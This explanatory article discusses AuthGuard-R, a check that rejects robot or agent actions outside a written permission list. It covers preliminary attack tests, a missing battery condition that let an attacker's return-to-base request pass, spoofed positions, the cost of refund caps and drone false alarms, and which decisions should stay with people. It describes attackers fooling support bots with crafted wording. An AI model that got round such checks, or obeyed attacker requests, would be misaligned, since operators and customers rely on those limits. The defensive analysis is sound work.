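The same check worked whether the model followed few attacks or most of them, which is useful evidence for checking actions outside the model. The perfect score is not very surprising, because the check compares each action with a written list of permissions and should reject anything outside the list every time. These tests show that the software did so correctly in the cases the researchers tried.

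The results are preliminary. The researchers did not use a physical robot or a simulator, and they tested only seven legitimate actions, too few to show how often the check would block ordinary work. It wrongly rejected none of the seven, but the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 35%.

In an early test, the check approved an attacker's request to send the robot back to base. The robot was supposed to return only when its battery was low, but the researchers had mistakenly left that condition out of the mission. After they added it, the check rejected the same request. A delivery drone would have a similar problem if its operator authorised it to fly anywhere in a city when it needed only one street.

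False positions could also get past the authorisation check. If a robot is in Room 103 but its sensors report Room 101, the check may approve a delivery to the wrong room. AuthGuard-R therefore can't replace independent sensors, just as a signed order can't show that a drone's satellite position is correct.

### Paying for the restrictions

These limits burden honest customers, including account owners who have lost access to every contact on file. Under a $50 refund cap, a customer with a faulty $400 lamp has to wait for an employee, even if the claim is obviously genuine.

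The shop then has to pay for that employee's time. If it receives 10,000 refund requests a month and sends 8% to staff, who spend six minutes on each, the reviews take 80 hours a month. Raising the cap would reduce this work but increase the possible loss from each account, and the shop can compare the two costs using its own figures.

For drones, false alarms can far outnumber attacks. If a company makes 1,000 flights a day and wrongly aborts 1% of them, it has 3,650 false alarms a year, even if it faces only one real attack in that time. Some of the aborted flights might be carrying medicine, and an emergency landing could be more dangerous than continuing. The company could respond to weaker warnings by checking another sensor first, and land the drone only when the evidence is stronger.

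AuthGuard-R rejects ordinary actions when its authorisation check fails, which can also stop legitimate missions. Chepuri and Srivastava propose a small set of emergency actions that remain available, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe place. A drone would need different ones, since it can't safely stop its motors in flight. They also suggest requiring more approvals for riskier actions, but expect that waiting for supervisors may take much longer than checking signatures.

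### Which decisions should stay with people?

A cap works well for refunds because the shop can decide how much money it is prepared to lose. The harm from a stolen account can't be capped in the same way, since an intruder who gets in for a minute may copy years of private messages. Even a bot that wrongly grants only one reset in every 10,000 requests would give away 100 accounts a year at a company that handles a million requests a year.

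There is a strong case for keeping agents from making some decisions alone, particularly when the harm is irreversible and falls on someone other than the operator. A support bot could collect the information for an account recovery but leave the final decision to an employee if the usual contacts are unavailable. A drone could suggest an emergency landing site outside its approved area but wait for a pilot's permission if it has enough battery.

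Operators can reasonably reply that people make mistakes too. A fraudster can deceive an employee over the phone, and a customer who urgently needs access to an account may be harmed by waiting for an employee. A drone that always needs a pilot's permission may be less safe when its link fails. The relevant comparison is therefore between the harm from the agent's errors and the harm from the errors and delays of the people who would otherwise decide.

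That reply is convincing for small, reversible actions with a firm limit. It is weaker for account recovery, because an attacker who finds wording that fools one copy of a bot can use it against every other copy, while different employees may notice different things. Human approval also provides little protection if employees don't have time to read the requests. An employee with 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so a company that wants careful decisions on account recovery has to let its software handle most routine refunds.
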